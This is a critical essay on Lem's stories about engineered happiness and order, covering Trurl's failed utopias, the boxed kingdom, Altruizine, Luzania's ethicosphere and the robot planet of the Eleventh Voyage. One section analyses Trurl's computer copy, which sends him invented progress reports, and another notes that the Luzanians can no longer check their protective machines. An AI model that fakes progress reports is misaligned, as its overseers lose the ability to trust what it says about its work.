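Trurl's unit of happiness, the hed, is of little use for diagnosing his failed societies. A civil war would lower the count of heds, but a stupor would raise it, and Trurl can tell that the stupor is a failure only by looking through the microscope and disliking what he sees. He is then relying on a judgment about good lives that he has never written into any of his recipes. He does not draw this lesson, though it may be the most practical one from his experiments.

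In the First Sally, which opens the Spanish version of Lem's *The Cyberiad* (1965), Klapaucius visits a warlike king who practises a theory of universal happiness. The king believes that laughing makes people happy, rather than the other way round, and that the mood improves when everybody says things are going splendidly. He therefore makes his subjects say so out loud, for their own good. He has replaced "Good day" with a greeting meaning roughly "How wonderful", while children up to fourteen have a special cheer and old people say "Congratulations". He drives through the streets in a coach shaped like a battleship, hears the crowds, and rejoices that the national spirit is growing stronger.

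The king may be partly right about psychology, since people sometimes cheer up at parties they did not want to attend. But he can no longer learn anything from his subjects' cheers, because they would cheer whatever they felt. Elsewhere in the kingdom, Klapaucius asks a child the way to the mayor's house and ends up in a dungeon, where his jailers torture him more from a sense of duty than from need. The king has also had the guillotines decorated with flowers. Trurl at least tries to measure what his creatures feel, while the king, who is the happiest person in his realm, measures what he has told people to say.

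The same tale contains the nearest thing in the book to a happy society, brought about by a trick. Klapaucius persuades the king, and Trurl the neighbouring king, to fit every soldier with a plug in front and a socket behind, so that a unit can join into one mind. The kings expect perfect discipline, but the joined minds become more intelligent as they grow. One battalion concludes that nothing exists outside itself, and so there is no king or enemy, and its commanders have to take it apart in secret. A column sent to storm a fortress paints an excellent abstract picture of it instead. In the end the two armies lose all interest in fighting and wander off together picking flowers. The constructors have made the soldiers intelligent enough to see that they have no quarrel, without designing them to be happy.

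### The researcher who did no research

After so many failures, Trurl concludes that the problem is too big for one engineer. He programs a copy of himself into a computer and tells it to find the formula for a happy society. The copy sends him encouraging reports.

Trurl's copy has his knowledge and talent, and it understands exactly what he wants, whereas the Phools' inventor had to guess what the council meant by order. The copy would be a safe delegate if misunderstanding the objective were the only risk in delegating.

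When the research still yields nothing he can use, Trurl goes to the cemetery to consult his old teacher, who is dead but, like many of the dead in this world of robots, can still talk. The teacher tells him he has been a fool, because the copy has been deceiving him with reports of progress that never took place.

This is less surprising given that a copy of Trurl wrote the reports. Trurl handed over the research because it was exhausting and seemed to lead nowhere, and a faithful copy would find it just as exhausting and be just as keen to get out of it. Both want a happy universe, but only the copy has to do the work, and Trurl sees only what the copy chooses to send him. The copy also knows precisely what Trurl would find convincing, so it is ideally placed to forge the reports.

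Lem had explored the difference between a man and his copy in the tale of King Zipperupus, also in *The Cyberiad*. The king dreams of a princess who died five centuries ago. An old man offers to model him atom by atom inside a black box that already contains the princess and the Middle Ages she lived in. As proof, he lets the king watch through a little window as an exact double of him goes through the same search. The king objects that this is only a portrait, since he is still standing outside. The old man says he will soon see to that and takes a hammer from under the bed. The king asks for another look at the princess, decides that her beauty was exaggerated in the chronicles, and leaves.

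Unlike Trurl, the king sees, for rather unheroic reasons, that copying a person produces a second person with his own position and interests from the first moment. The old man's hammer would remove the conflict between them by removing the original, while Trurl keeps both and assumes there is no conflict.

Trurl could have protected himself only by checking the work, which meant understanding a proposed society well enough to tell whether its people were really happy. He had tried to do that at the microscope and got tired of it. The tale does not make checking look impossible, though, and Trurl accepts the reports for so long because they are good news.

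### A kingdom in a box

Six years before "Kobyszczę", Lem gave Trurl a smaller commission of the same sort in *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*. Trurl is flying alone, because urgent duties have kept Klapaucius at home, when he sees somebody waving wildly on an asteroid. This is Excelsius the Tartarian, a king whose subjects have deposed him and left him there. Excelsius demands his throne back, and his iron fingers clutch the air as if they already had his subjects by the throat.

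Trurl will not restore Excelsius to his throne, since that would cause untold suffering, but he feels sorry for the king and thinks he can please him without endangering anyone. He builds a kingdom with towns, rivers, armies, a council of sages, conspirators, informers, a handful of traitors and one great poet, and fits it all into a box three feet by two by two and a half. The box has a curved glass lid that magnifies everything inside. Trurl shows Excelsius how to use knobs carved with eagles and lions to program wars, put down rebellions and collect taxes.

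The king tries out the box by declaring a state of emergency, martial law, a curfew and a special levy. A year there passes in barely a minute. He then abolishes one death penalty, lowers the levy and lifts the emergency, and a cry of gratitude goes up, like the squeaking of mice lifted by their tails. Trurl goes home pleased with himself.

Klapaucius is horrified. Trurl first argues that his creation is only a model, but Klapaucius objects that its size is irrelevant. The people in the box need months to travel from the capital to the edge, and our own civilization would look like a model to one a hundred million times larger.

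Trurl next says that the events are not genuine, because he programmed them and they are only electrons moving about. Klapaucius makes him admit that the processes organize themselves, then points out that their own fears and longings are also movements of tiny charges. He argues that if this makes the subjects' pain unreal, Trurl's pain is unreal too.

Klapaucius then imagines a torturer who makes his victims more lifelike step by step, from a wooden idol that feels nothing, to a doll that only groans through a recording in its belly, to dolls that beg for mercy, weep, bleed and fear death. When the imitation is perfect, he says, "the semblance becomes the truth". Trurl retorts that electrons also move in phonograph records, and that nobody can tell from the electrons whether the subjects feel anything. Klapaucius answers that "a sufferer is one who behaves like a sufferer". He adds that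 a record will not run errands or fall on its knees, and that if he opened Trurl's head he would find only electrons there too.

The claim that anyone who behaves like a sufferer is suffering is too strong as it stands, because an actor can behave like a sufferer on stage and feel fine. Klapaucius could reply that the actor stops when the play ends and that his behaviour at home would show he had been pretending, while the king's subjects have no life offstage and really do die when he beheads them. This improves the argument but still does not prove that they feel pain. We cannot feel other people's pain either, and we do not normally wait for proof of it before objecting to torture.

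Klapaucius then challenges Trurl to prove that the subjects do not feel. Trurl quietly admits that he cannot, because he made any such proof impossible before he started. Otherwise, the king would sooner or later have discovered that he was ruling puppets and lost the pleasure of governing.

Trurl's goal of entertaining Excelsius conflicts from the start with the constraint that there be no victims. To enjoy himself, Excelsius has to believe in his victims, and to keep him believing through a lifetime of close inspection, Trurl has to make them behave like real ones in every respect. But Trurl's only ground for saying that there are no victims is that the subjects are not real. A cruder kingdom would have met the constraint but bored the king. The finished one entertains him but has victims, and Trurl can believe otherwise only because he calls it a model.

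Time runs faster inside the box, which makes things worse. If a year inside lasts a minute outside, 60 years pass in an hour and 1,440 in a day. Klapaucius says that whole centuries have gone by in the hours since Trurl came home, and five hours would indeed make 300 years. Trurl meant to spare two small kingdoms one bad reign, but his box produces about fifty generations of tyranny a day.

Trurl and Klapaucius rush back to undo the kingdom Trurl made. Trurl says he will take it away, and begins to say that he will destroy it, but chokes on the word. He proposes an election instead. Klapaucius objects that Trurl made them all feudal lords or shiftless vassals, so he would first have to take the whole structure apart. Trurl asks where changing structures ends and tampering with minds begins, and Klapaucius has no answer. The same question applies to the societies under the microscope, where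 the builder also has to choose between people who will spoil the plan and people he has altered to fit it.

The constructors do not have to decide, because the subjects have already broken out of the box and covered the asteroid with cities, bridges and boats. They have made the remains of the glass into a temple, and a mushroom cloud the size of a thimble shows that they have discovered atomic energy. What looks like one of the king's steel boots passes in orbit, and a new moon with the stern face of Excelsius hangs above the asteroid. His second set of subjects has got rid of him as thoroughly as the first did, without help from either constructor.

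### Feelings by water supply

The drug that Klapaucius mentions to Trurl comes from "Altruizine" (1965). The story's full title in the *Ciberíada* of 1988 describes it as the true story of how a hermit wanted to make the cosmos happy and what resulted.

Bonhomius the hermit wants to do good and has heard that some beings have reached the Highest Possible Level of Development. Klapaucius, who has seen them, reports that they lie about doing nothing. They could presumably abolish every evil in the universe, so he pressed for an explanation of why they don't. He was told that they had intervened many times on behalf of less advanced peoples, with dreadful results, and had concluded that nobody can impose happiness on a society from outside. They are idle because they have already achieved everything. Discussing poetry and engineering in another of the tales, Rothfork similarly remarks that an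 engineering that has created a utopia "has nothing more to offer".

Bonhomius ignores the warning and obtains Altruizine, a drug that makes everyone within about fifty yards of a person feel whatever that person feels. Its inventor reasons that people who share their neighbours' feelings will want them to be happy and will help them when they are in pain, to spare themselves. Bonhomius puts the drug in a human community's water supply. An excited crowd soon gathers outside the house of a newly married couple. People who are ill, in pain or miserable get no help from their neighbours, who beat them and drive them away.

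Altruizine makes people feel the pain of anyone within fifty yards, and its inventor has overlooked the effect of that limit. If a man has toothache, the thirty people living within range can stop their own pain by finding him a dentist, which may take all day and cost money. They can also have two strong men carry him out of range to the end of the lane, which takes a couple of minutes. The drug gives them a powerful reason to end the pain they feel, but it doesn't make them care about the man as an altruist would, so they have no reason to prefer the remedy that ends his pain too.

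Stronger fellow feeling would not fix this, because more pain makes the quick remedy more attractive. If the drug had unlimited range, the neighbours could not escape the pain by distance, but they could still kill the sufferer. Bonhomius feels none of this pain because the drug does not work on robots. Like the Phools' council when it found the first discs legal, he experiments on people whose losses he does not share, although the experiment eventually hurts him too.

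Malapusticus Pandemonius, the disguised Marx in the tale of the three storytelling machines, relies on followers rather than a drug or a box. Because those followers are robots, the result, according to Lem.pl, includes "a devastating decline in the vital voltage" as well as bloodshed. Trurl can throw away a microscope slide when the society on it fails, but Malapusticus's followers try out his society at full size, so its failure can't be discarded.

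### Bad materials or a bad engineer

Critics disagree about why these schemes fail. In his interview with Academia, Jarzębski says that Lem came to mock the orders, especially the ethical ones, that he had once hoped people would carry into space. Jarzębski gives "Kobyszczę" as an example and says the happy society fails because people are bad and give in to their lowest instincts.

This explanation fits the warring societies under the microscope, and it fits the neighbours in "Altruizine" fairly well, although ordinary people in unbearable pain might act much the same way. It does not fit the contemplator, which has no low instincts but still fails, or the Seventh Sally. Excelsius is certainly bad, but Trurl knew that before he began, and the people in the box suffer because he built them so well.

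Rothfork thinks the main point of *The Cyberiad* is that engineering defeats itself without humanistic guidance and judgment. He also doubts that technology could satisfy people's wishes, because nobody understands where they come from, and he notes that Trurl's "Machine to Grant Your Every Wish" is a fake with Trurl hiding inside. The Seventh Sally gives his reading some support, since Lem remarks there that Trurl made the trip without Klapaucius. Had his friend come along, he might have objected before Trurl started building.

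But good guidance does not achieve much elsewhere. Klapaucius warns Trurl at the start of "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness", and Trurl carries on. In the Seventh Sally, Klapaucius wins the argument about the box but cannot say what they should do. Bonhomius, who has thought about goodness more than anybody, does the most direct harm. Rothfork also worked from the English *Cyberiad* of 1974, which lacks "Kobyszczę", and his essay does not discuss the plot of the Seventh Sally. He quotes Klapaucius's line about semblance becoming truth, but applies it to the power of fiction without mentioning the creatures who suffer in the box.

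Critics also disagree about Lem's mood. Rothfork finds a cheerful writer who sees no reason for despair and plays the game because it may be fun. Jarzębski says that Lem's remarks about what awaits us grew more pessimistic as he neared the end of his life, and Gräfrath reads Lem as a Schopenhauerian who is gloomy on principle. The difference may be partly due to timing, since Rothfork published his essay in 1977 and Jarzębski was looking back over a whole career. In Jarzębski's account, Lem's next idea, in *Observation on the Spot*, was to stop trying to make people good or happy and instead leave them their wickedness but surround them with a world that prevents them from acting on it.

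## Observation on the Spot: a society where machines make harm impossible

In *Observation on the Spot* (1982), Ijon Tichy travels to the planet Encja to correct his account of it in the Fourteenth Voyage, when he had mistaken one of its moons, an amusement park, for the planet. He finds two hostile states, both inhabited by intelligent flightless birds whom Lem hardly distinguishes from people. Kurdlandia is a poor swamp under police rule. Luzania is rich and democratic, and nobody there can hurt anybody, because the Luzanians have filled their surroundings with tiny machines that prevent it.

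The lack of an English edition would probably not have surprised Lem. In letters to Franz Rottensteiner, written while he was working on the novel and printed with *Article Abstracts on Stanislaw Lem*, he expected "enormous" difficulties for translators and considered adding a Polish-Polish dictionary to explain his invented words. He also gave Shakespeare a speaking part in iambic pentameter. But the book was widely available in Polish, and the second edition alone ran to 100,350 copies, according to Lemopedia's *Inspection at the Scene of the Crime Polish WL 1983*.

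### Why the Luzanians rebuilt their surroundings

The planet's great ancient philosopher, Xirax, teaches that the world is unjust to living things because destroying is easier than creating, and killing is easier than bringing back to life. Another thinker objects that the living do these things to each other, so the world is not to blame. Xirax answers that even someone whom nobody kills must die, killed by his own body, which is part of the world. He imagines two better worlds, an impartial one where saving a life would be as easy as taking it, and a friendly one where saving it would be easier.

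Luzania tries to build a friendly society where machines make harm impossible. *Betryzacja i etykosfera* ("Betrization and the Ethicosphere"; Kobiela, 2022) connects this attempt with what Lem called the "technology of ethics", the use of technical means to reduce evil before it happens. Lem's earlier novel *Return from the Stars* (1961) uses a different method. Everyone in it undergoes "betrization" in early childhood, a compulsory treatment in which enzymes act on the developing brain. It cuts aggressive drives by 80 to 88 per cent. Some people can still pretend to murder a dummy, but only if they are completely certain it is one. Betrization also cuts the willingness to risk one's own life by about 87 per cent, and an astronaut who returns to this gentle society finds it shallow and without curiosity.

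The Luzanians leave people's minds as they are and change everything around them. Jarzębski lists the troubles that came first: too many cars, which ruined the environment, then a frenzy of consumption, then a wave of armed attacks. The country came close to war and self-destruction. Anix, one of its oldest philosophers, tells Tichy that the ethicosphere was "a drowning man's straw", not a dream of perfection, and that the Luzanians had no other way.

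### How the ethicosphere stops a slap

The tiny machines, each a logical element about the size of a molecule, are called *bystry*, from a Polish adjective meaning "quick" or "bright". The Luzanians have put them into everything, including clothes, floors and the air, where they form a network that can change the properties of solid objects almost instantly. The aim, as Kobiela quotes it, is to rid society of crime, vice, poverty, disasters "and every other evil". The artificial environment is meant to make ethical rules as unbreakable as the laws of physics, so that a Luzanian can no more stab his neighbour than walk through a wall.

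The director of the Institute for Ennobling the Environment gives Tichy a practical lesson by politely asking him for a slap in the face. Tichy swings moderately so as not to knock the man over, but his arm stops in mid-air because the sleeve of his jacket has stiffened like a tin pipe. With great effort he can bend his elbow a little. As his intention to strike fades, the cloth slowly goes limp again.

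The director explains that the intention to attack changes the body. Adrenaline enters the blood, the muscles tense slightly, and a shift in ion balance alters the skin's electric charge. The bystry detect these changes and act on whatever is nearest.

Tichy wonders what would happen if he took off the jacket, and realizes that his shirt is already getting ready. He asks about taking off the shirt too. The delighted director urges him not to be shy. Tichy unties his tie, strips to the waist, hitches up his trousers and asks permission. The director pushes his face forward. Tichy swings, his feet shoot apart as if the floor were oiled ice, and he falls flat.

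Kobiela explains that the bystry look for signs of aggression in a possible attacker and of fear in a possible victim, so in theory they would not disturb a well-matched sadomasochistic couple. But the scene at the institute suggests a stricter system. The director is not afraid and has asked for the blow, and Tichy bears him no ill will, yet the bystry stop the blow twice. Consent seems to count for very little here, whereas the order machine in the Twenty-fourth Voyage let people destroy themselves as long as nobody forced them.

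In a later edition of *The Philosophy of Chance*, his treatise on literature, Lem discussed how to tell violence from other excitement. He assumed that the bystry would work like a much better lie detector and would learn to distinguish assault from play, sport and sex. They would have to make very few mistakes. Suppose that a city of a million people has 100 real attempts at violence a day, and that each inhabitant has two harmless bursts of excitement that look similar. If the bystry misread one harmless burst in a hundred, they would interfere without reason 20,000 times a day, or 200 times for every real attack. Even one mistake in ten thousand would produce two false alarms for each attack. Most would only stiffen somebody's sleeve for a moment, which is a small inconvenience compared with a murder, but people would notice them.

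The bystry also protect people from accidents by cushioning collisions and breaking down poisons. They prevent disease and can provide a kind of immortality. Anix died when bystry entered his body and took over its workings, but they have kept him going ever since. In a half-joking magazine piece of 1980, Lem extended the idea to war. His particles would take the energy out of anything moving very fast, so bomb splinters would drift slowly enough for people to pick them out of the air.

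The machines do not change people's wishes, opinions or characters. The philosopher Adam Grobler, whom Kobiela quotes, says that Luzanians can be wicked to each other "but only with a powerless wickedness". They can clench a fist but cannot hit anyone with it. Jarzębski describes the intended bargain as the greatest possible freedom in whatever does not harm others, with gentle but firm restraint in whatever does.

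### Who understands the machines

*Granice modernizacji, rubieże utopii* ("The Limits of Modernization, the Frontiers of Utopia"; Hryniewicz, 2023) recounts how Luzanian scientists lost track of what they knew. By the planet's twenty-second century, somebody had certainly studied any given phenomenon, but nobody could find out where. Experts calculated that in about fifty years, university computers would do nothing except search other computers, and that a search might take decades. The Luzanians founded a discipline of looking things up, but it failed. They then closed down science done by people and gave the work to the bystry, which were faster and more reliable and could replace experiments with mathematical models. Only the humanities escaped automation, because they were inconsistent and illogical.

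Each generation of bystry improves the next. Eventually a volume the size of a grain of sand holds the mental power of a hundred university faculties, and nobody can tell whether the people are steering the bystry or the other way round. The bystry go on doing what people made them for, but they get so good at it that nobody at the beginning could have guessed the result. The novel explicitly rejects the familiar story of a robot revolt, saying that bystry rebel about as much as wheat growing in a field. Lem compares the process to a carriage ride in which the horses obey the reins at first, then speed up and take the passenger along roads he does not know. A civilization, however, is harder to turn back than a carriage.

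The director can explain why Tichy's sleeve went stiff, so the Luzanians know something about how their protection works. But they have given up research, and have presumably lost most of their ability to check the bystry or replace them if they fail. People who have never had to duck a punch or lock a door would also be poorly prepared for such a failure.

### What the Luzanians resent

In his letters of August 1979, Lem outlines a plan in which the Luzanian government follows "hedomatics", a science that measures how much ecstasy a citizen's nerves can carry in a lifetime. The supply of pleasures far exceeds what nerves can carry, so engineers increase their capacity, and the altered citizens behave rather like people under torture. This is literal-minded optimization, and it repeats Trurl's error of counting happiness in heds.

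The ethicosphere has a much better objective. "Nobody should come to harm" means more or less what the Luzanians want it to mean, and the bystry do not achieve it by a trick such as getting rid of the people. A critic cannot repair the ethicosphere by closing a loophole in its instructions, because Luzanians object to what it does when it works as intended.

Tichy sees the drawback most clearly in a park, where he watches a small child try to hit another and fail. Jarzębski describes the children's experience as torment. Kobiela reports that the literary scholar Łukasz Kucharczyk considers this morally worse than betrization, because betrization removes the wish to hit, while the Luzanian child keeps the wish and fails every time. Kucharczyk may be right about the frustration, but the child who is spared the blow would probably disagree with his judgment.

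Adults look for ways to escape. Some young Luzanians admire Kurdlandia and imitate its food and customs, which they see as closer to nature. Jarzębski compares them to the French and American students of the 1960s who waved Mao's little red book. Others travel to Kurdlandia to spend time without bystry. In his letters, Lem adds that suicide attempts have a special attraction because the state prevents suicide despite its motto, "Live and do whatever you will."

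The most determined dissidents kidnap Tichy soon after he arrives and announce that they will kill him. They have nothing against him, but they hope that the ethicosphere does not protect a visitor from another planet. It does, and the attempt fails. Lem explained in the letters that people in Luzania try to kill to triumph over an environment that forces them to be good, not because they want their victims dead.

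The ethicosphere has thus created a new motive for murder. But the rebels are also the best argument for keeping it, since they would have killed a harmless stranger to make a point about freedom. If the Luzanians dismantled it, the rebels would lose their reason to kill, but people with older motives could once more act on them.

The philosopher Xaimarnox argues, more subtly, that misery at least drives people to climb out of it, while free and unlimited prosperity leaves them nothing to strive for. In his view, nothing destroys a person's humanity like bliss obtained for nothing and without other people. Nobody needs to be kind, because offering help becomes as pointless as giving alms to a millionaire. Yet people still want someone to blame for their condition. They cannot attack their own happiness, so they turn on each other, and the state has to protect them from one another. The result,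 he says, is "a universal paradise in which everyone sits with his own hell inside him" and cannot inflict it on others.

Much of this complaint is about wealth rather than the bystry's police work. A society that stopped people hitting each other but did not also hand out everything free could still leave them plenty of reasons to help, such as loneliness or old age. Kobiela similarly argues that if the novel is a thought experiment about the ethicosphere, it is not a clean one, because Luzania's politics and general abundance change at the same time, and the reader cannot tell which change causes the unhappiness.

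### The rival state

Kurdlandia is named after *kurdles*, gigantic animals that live in its marshes. The state's leading idea is that citizens should live inside them. This is extremely uncomfortable, and the leaders live fairly well in the capital instead. A large bureaucracy and police force keep everyone else in terror. One scholarship holder ends up in a penal company for a slip of the tongue while shouting slogans in praise of the leaders.

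Lem intended the two countries partly as an allegory of East and West, and described Luzania as something like the United States five hundred years from now. Anix denies that the two countries differ in any important way. He argues that both want the advantages of living in society without its usual miseries, and that both use outside means to reconcile people to a lack of freedom, without any inner effort from the people themselves. He says "our prisons" are more comfortable and less visible than the Kurdlandian ones, but that the Luzanians are still prisoners.

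Jarzębski does not accept this, and the details support him. When some Luzanians ignore a rule that a person must undergo a certain trial alone, nothing happens, and an official tells Tichy that nobody even checks. Luzania can tolerate small breaches of its rules, while Kurdlandia punishes a misplaced word. Jarzębski grants that Luzania's problems are hard but thinks that people there can work on them one at a time. He sees no sign that Xaimarnox's darkest prophecies have come true.

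Anix's comparison does have some force as a warning about the means. A Luzanian has nobody to overthrow, while a Kurdlandian at least knows who is oppressing him and could in principle overthrow him.

### The prisons and the lampshade

The novel's best argument about the ethicosphere takes place before Tichy sees it. For company on his flight, he brings programs that simulate real and invented people, including the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper, two professors of Luzanian studies, and his Swiss lawyer, Sputnik Finkelstein.

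The professors explain why the Luzanians wanted an artificial environment. If unpleasant things ought to become fewer and pleasant ones more numerous, the best state of affairs is the one with the most goods and freedoms and the least danger, illness and drudgery. But nobody can stand living in it. At some unknown point on the way there, progress turns into its opposite. Since people also want different things, no single system can please them all, but an intelligent environment can treat each person in the way that suits him.

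Russell and Popper are appalled. They think that merely knowing that something out of reach has arranged one's fate is a catastrophe for reason and a call to revolt, and they predict countless new forms of madness and despair. Russell calls the ethicosphere "individual little prisons, invisible straitjackets in enormous numbers". He thinks any sufficiently powerful drive towards universal happiness ends with building jails.

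Kobiela finds the comparison with a prison unconvincing, because a prison takes away a person's freedom while the ethicosphere only makes his bad actions ineffective. But a prisoner can also try whatever he likes, and the walls make his attempts ineffective. The difference is how much each of them blocks, since a prison also prevents harmless acts, such as visiting one's mother.

This defence works much better for harm to others than for danger to oneself. Kobiela points out that the bystry enforce two separate rules, one against attacking people and one against putting oneself at risk. A climber who cannot fall has lost something he valued, and nobody else is safer for it. Lem thought that people would lose interest in mountaineering if it carried no real danger. The Luzanians could keep the first rule and drop the second, which would answer much of Russell's objection, but Lem does not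 seriously explore this option in the novel or in his comments.

Finkelstein speaks last. He begins with a story about his father, a second-hand bookseller in a small Polish town. A temperance magazine once asked his father for an article. His father replied that only abstainers read the magazine, to feel superior, and that any drunkard who found the article wrapped round his herring would get drunk out of sorrow. Finkelstein likewise doubts that Lord Russell's wise books about happiness and morality ever saved one fly from having its wings pulled off.

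Finkelstein then says that at fifteen he was in a death camp. The second deputy commandant, Katzmann, took him on to clean his quarters. It was summer, and the boy polished the floors without a shirt. Katzmann liked his back and decided to have a lampshade made from the skin for his wife's birthday, so he found a tattooist among the prisoners and ordered a picture. Finkelstein cut notches in his belt to count the days he had left. Before the birthday, a letter came from Hamburg to say that Katzmann's wife and children had died in an air raid. Finkelstein watched him weep and ask God what he had done to deserve such misfortune. Katzmann left for the funeral and never came back, and his successor kept the boy alive in case Katzmann married again.

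Finkelstein concludes that people should be satisfied with the absence of misery, and that some things must not be done for the sake of anything else. In another passage, evidently also his, he applies this to Luzania, asking whether it isn't better if nobody can make a lampshade out of anybody. He admits that preventing evil is itself an evil for those who are miserable unless others suffer, but answers, "But let them be unhappy."

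Finkelstein asks for a short list of things that nobody may do for any purpose, whereas Trurl wanted a happy society and the Phools' council a perfect one. The ethicosphere enforces such a list on everybody at once. Finkelstein also answers the complaint that Luzanian goodness has no moral worth because it comes from outside, pointing out that Katzmann had a conscience of his own and loved his family, and neither stopped him. Russell and Popper worry about what happens to the character of someone who cannot do wrong, while Finkelstein worries about the boy on the floor, who does not care why the man behind him fails to harm him.

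His argument does not solve the problem of control. In the camp, the murderers owned the machinery, and an environment as powerful as Luzania's would have served them even better. The Luzanian system is safe only as long as the bystry work as intended, and no Luzanian can make sure that they do.

### What Lem thought of it

Lem leaned towards the critics but never quite joined them. In *The Philosophy of Chance* he called Luzania a "synthetically incapacitated" society, in which compulsion comes from outside and not from a morality that people have made their own. He wrote that synthetic goodness had turned out to be highly suspect, but he thought nobody could say in the abstract whether submitting to such care would be worth it. When the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski labelled him an ideologist of technocracy, he replied that studying a utopia does not make a writer its supporter. Much later,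 after reading about research into intelligent clothing, he said he would do without any garment that took so much interest in him, and he found it hard to say where an undershirt's tactful suggestion becomes an order.

Lem's letters show that he wanted more than a satire. He wrote that humanity would really have to solve these problems one day, and that he had to present them as a story because he could not discuss them abstractly, as he had in *Summa Technologiae*, his long essay on the future of technology. Jarzębski connects this with an older complaint. In a pessimistic mood, Lem supposed that 95 per cent of humanity's possible roads lead to ruin, but he refused to believe that all of them do, and he blamed other science fiction authors for never trying to design a tolerable place to live. Jarzębski sees Luzania as Lem's own attempt to do so, and the ethicosphere as a lesser evil that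 keeps a greater one in check. In Luzania, scientists propose technical solutions and a democratic public accepts or refuses them. *Inspection at the Scene of the Crime*, the short description on the official site Lem.pl, is less hopeful and stresses the emptiness and suffering that a protective but "cold" technology cannot remove.

Kobiela thinks that much of the moral criticism is misplaced because the ethicosphere has little to do with ethics. The bystry react to bodies and take no account of the reasons that make an act good or bad. He would rename it the "securitosphere" and judge it like other safety measures, by how well it works and by its drawbacks. This is a useful correction, although Lem was partly responsible for the confusion, since he called his invention synthetic ethics and offered it as a replacement for moral norms that had collapsed. Hryniewicz, by contrast, treats Finkelstein's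 speech as the moral centre of the book. He reads the novel alongside the philosopher Martin Heidegger's lectures on technology and concludes that progress needs a clear idea of what people must not lose.

Majewski's book on Lem's utopianism concentrates on the essays *Dialogues* and *Summa Technologiae* and brings in the fiction only marginally, so it gives a background to the novel more than an interpretation of it. He reads *Summa Technologiae* as a utopian project of "autoevolution", in which humanity begins to plan its biology instead of leaving it to chance. He finds a "utopian liberalism" behind the project that takes human rationality for granted. Luzania fits this picture badly. Its citizens were rational enough to design the ethicosphere and accept it, but they needed it because they could not trust themselves, and they engineered sleeves and floors and left human nature alone.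 By 1982 Lem seems to have relied much less on the assumption of rationality that Majewski finds in the essays.

In the 1980 magazine piece that proposed slow-moving bombs, Lem also wished he could wake one morning to find that everything since his school-leaving exams, including the war and the camps, had been a bad dream. Tichy tries something similar at the end of the novel. He remembers waking from a nightmare about the future in *The Futurological Congress* and makes every effort to wake again, but "there was no other waking world".

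## Robot rule without robots and perfect order without a machine

The Luzanians can no longer really check the machines that protect them. In the Eleventh Voyage, Ijon Tichy gets inside the computer that rules a planet and finds a clerk at a desk with tea and biscuits. In the Thirteenth Voyage, police, courts and officials with theories govern without a machine. Even so, the rules in both tales are about as strange as the Phools'.

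### The planet of the iron men

The Eleventh Voyage in Lem's (1979) *Diarios de las estrellas*, the Spanish edition of *The Star Diaries*, opens with a secret meeting about a cargo ship that disappeared about sixty years earlier. Its computer had gone mad, thrown out the crew and settled on a planet with everything it could strip from the ship. It built robots there and now rules them. Their newspapers refer to people as "sticky ones" (*lepniaki* in Polish) and call for the planet to annex Earth. An elderly professor of electrical psychiatry explains that the ship was carrying memory units full of old dictionaries and books about murder and torture, which the computer must have absorbed. That would account for the robots' antique grammar and cruelty. In nine years, Earth has sent 2,786 agents disguised as robots, and none has come back.

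Tichy volunteers. Technicians lock him into iron armour with a food hatch and warn him never to sneeze. On the planet, where a very sharp butcher's knife costs 30 iron plates, a poster offers 1,000 for a sticky one's head and threatens to unscrew anybody who helps one. The inhabitants' main amusement is chopping up dolls that beg for mercy. To look normal, Tichy chops up a plastic calf, and his hosts bring him a new one every night because they think he loves it.

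The police arrest him anyway. He spends a week in a cell, eating his belt and the tongues of his boots, before guards take him to the palace. The computer's voice, coming from behind a black curtain, offers him a choice of executions and then a pardon if he becomes a secret informer and exposes other humans. Tichy agrees, and an official enters him in a register. He returns to his rocket and finds that somebody has smashed it.

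That evening Tichy sees a squad of guards outside the city slip one by one into the bushes. The nearest one opens a hatch in his armour with a key like Tichy's and stuffs himself with wild berries. Tichy whispers that he is human too. The man is overjoyed. He has been there for five years and can no longer talk normally, and he asks Tichy to meet him the next day. In the morning Tichy finds a chalk cross on his own armour, which the man has put there so that the police can find Tichy.

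Tichy rubs it out and chalks at least 400 crosses on passers-by. The next evening he marks several berry-eaters with small circles. He arrests one of them in the computer's name and takes an hour to unscrew his head. Inside is a pale, terrified man who swears that he is a registered informer and knows of no other human on the planet. Tichy spends the following week unscrewing the heads of people picked at random off the street, and all of them are human.

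### Silence or confession

Tichy concludes that the real robots rusted on the damp planet and that the computer replaced them with the spies Earth kept sending. Each captured agent thinks he is alone among robots and longs to find another human. But any human he found would have saved his own life by promising to inform. A citizen who realizes that his neighbour is a man therefore has even more reason to keep quiet, since a robot might not work for the police.

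Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary life in the armour is worth 20 to a citizen, the same life with one friend to talk to is worth 30, and death is worth 0.

| What the citizen does | His neighbour keeps the secret | His neighbour reports him |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps silent | 20 | 20 |
| Confesses that he is human | 30 | 0 |

Silence is safe whatever the neighbour is like, but confession is worth the risk only if the neighbour is more than two-thirds likely to keep the secret.

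The neighbour must also weigh his options, because the confession may be a police test. If he reports it, he keeps his old life and earns some favour at the palace, worth, say, 25 in all. If he says nothing, he gets 30 when the confession is genuine and 0 when it is a test. He will therefore stay quiet only if he is more than five-sixths sure that the speaker is sincere, and a secret policeman would say the same words. The citizen can work this out too, so he does not confess. The man in the bushes may have been truly happy to meet Tichy and still have thought it safer to chalk him.

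The Phools' denunciations emptied their cities in a night, but on this planet the fear of denunciation keeps everything running for years. It also makes people show more enthusiasm than they feel. Tichy thinks that converts have to seem more robotic than the robots, which would explain why his defence lawyer shouts at him louder than a prosecutor. If his hosts are human too, the nightly calves are a courtesy that neither side enjoys. (Lem is careless here, since the host breakfasts on boiling oil and takes off his outer casing to chop.)

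A few citizens do seem to have told the truth. The director of the city's clinic mentions that robots can go mad, that the worst delusion is the belief that one is human, and that such cases have increased a good deal lately. The other citizens learn nothing from such a confession, because the clinic has already classified it as an illness. In time the pretence also affects how people think. Tichy catches himself thinking in the robots' grammar and starts to find the human face naked and indecent.

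The guards in the bushes are a harder case. They march out together, scatter, eat noisily within earshot of one another and march back. They can hardly all believe that they are the only human in the squad. Tichy supposes that several agents discovered the secret before him and that it changed nothing. Each guard may know about the others without knowing whether they know about him, or whether they would admit it. The planet lacks *common knowledge*, meaning facts that everybody knows and that everybody knows everybody else knows.

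### What is left for the computer to do

Tichy takes off his armour, climbs a drainpipe into the palace with a butcher's knife and finds a half-open door in the computer's enormous wall. Behind it a low-grade clerk named Argusson is filling in forms. He falls to his knees and says that he only handles the personnel files and that the head of his department on Earth arranged everything. The official purpose, he says, was to make the service more efficient and to find out whether agents would rather die than go over to the enemy, but the main motive was the funds. No agent has returned, because all of them chose to go over.

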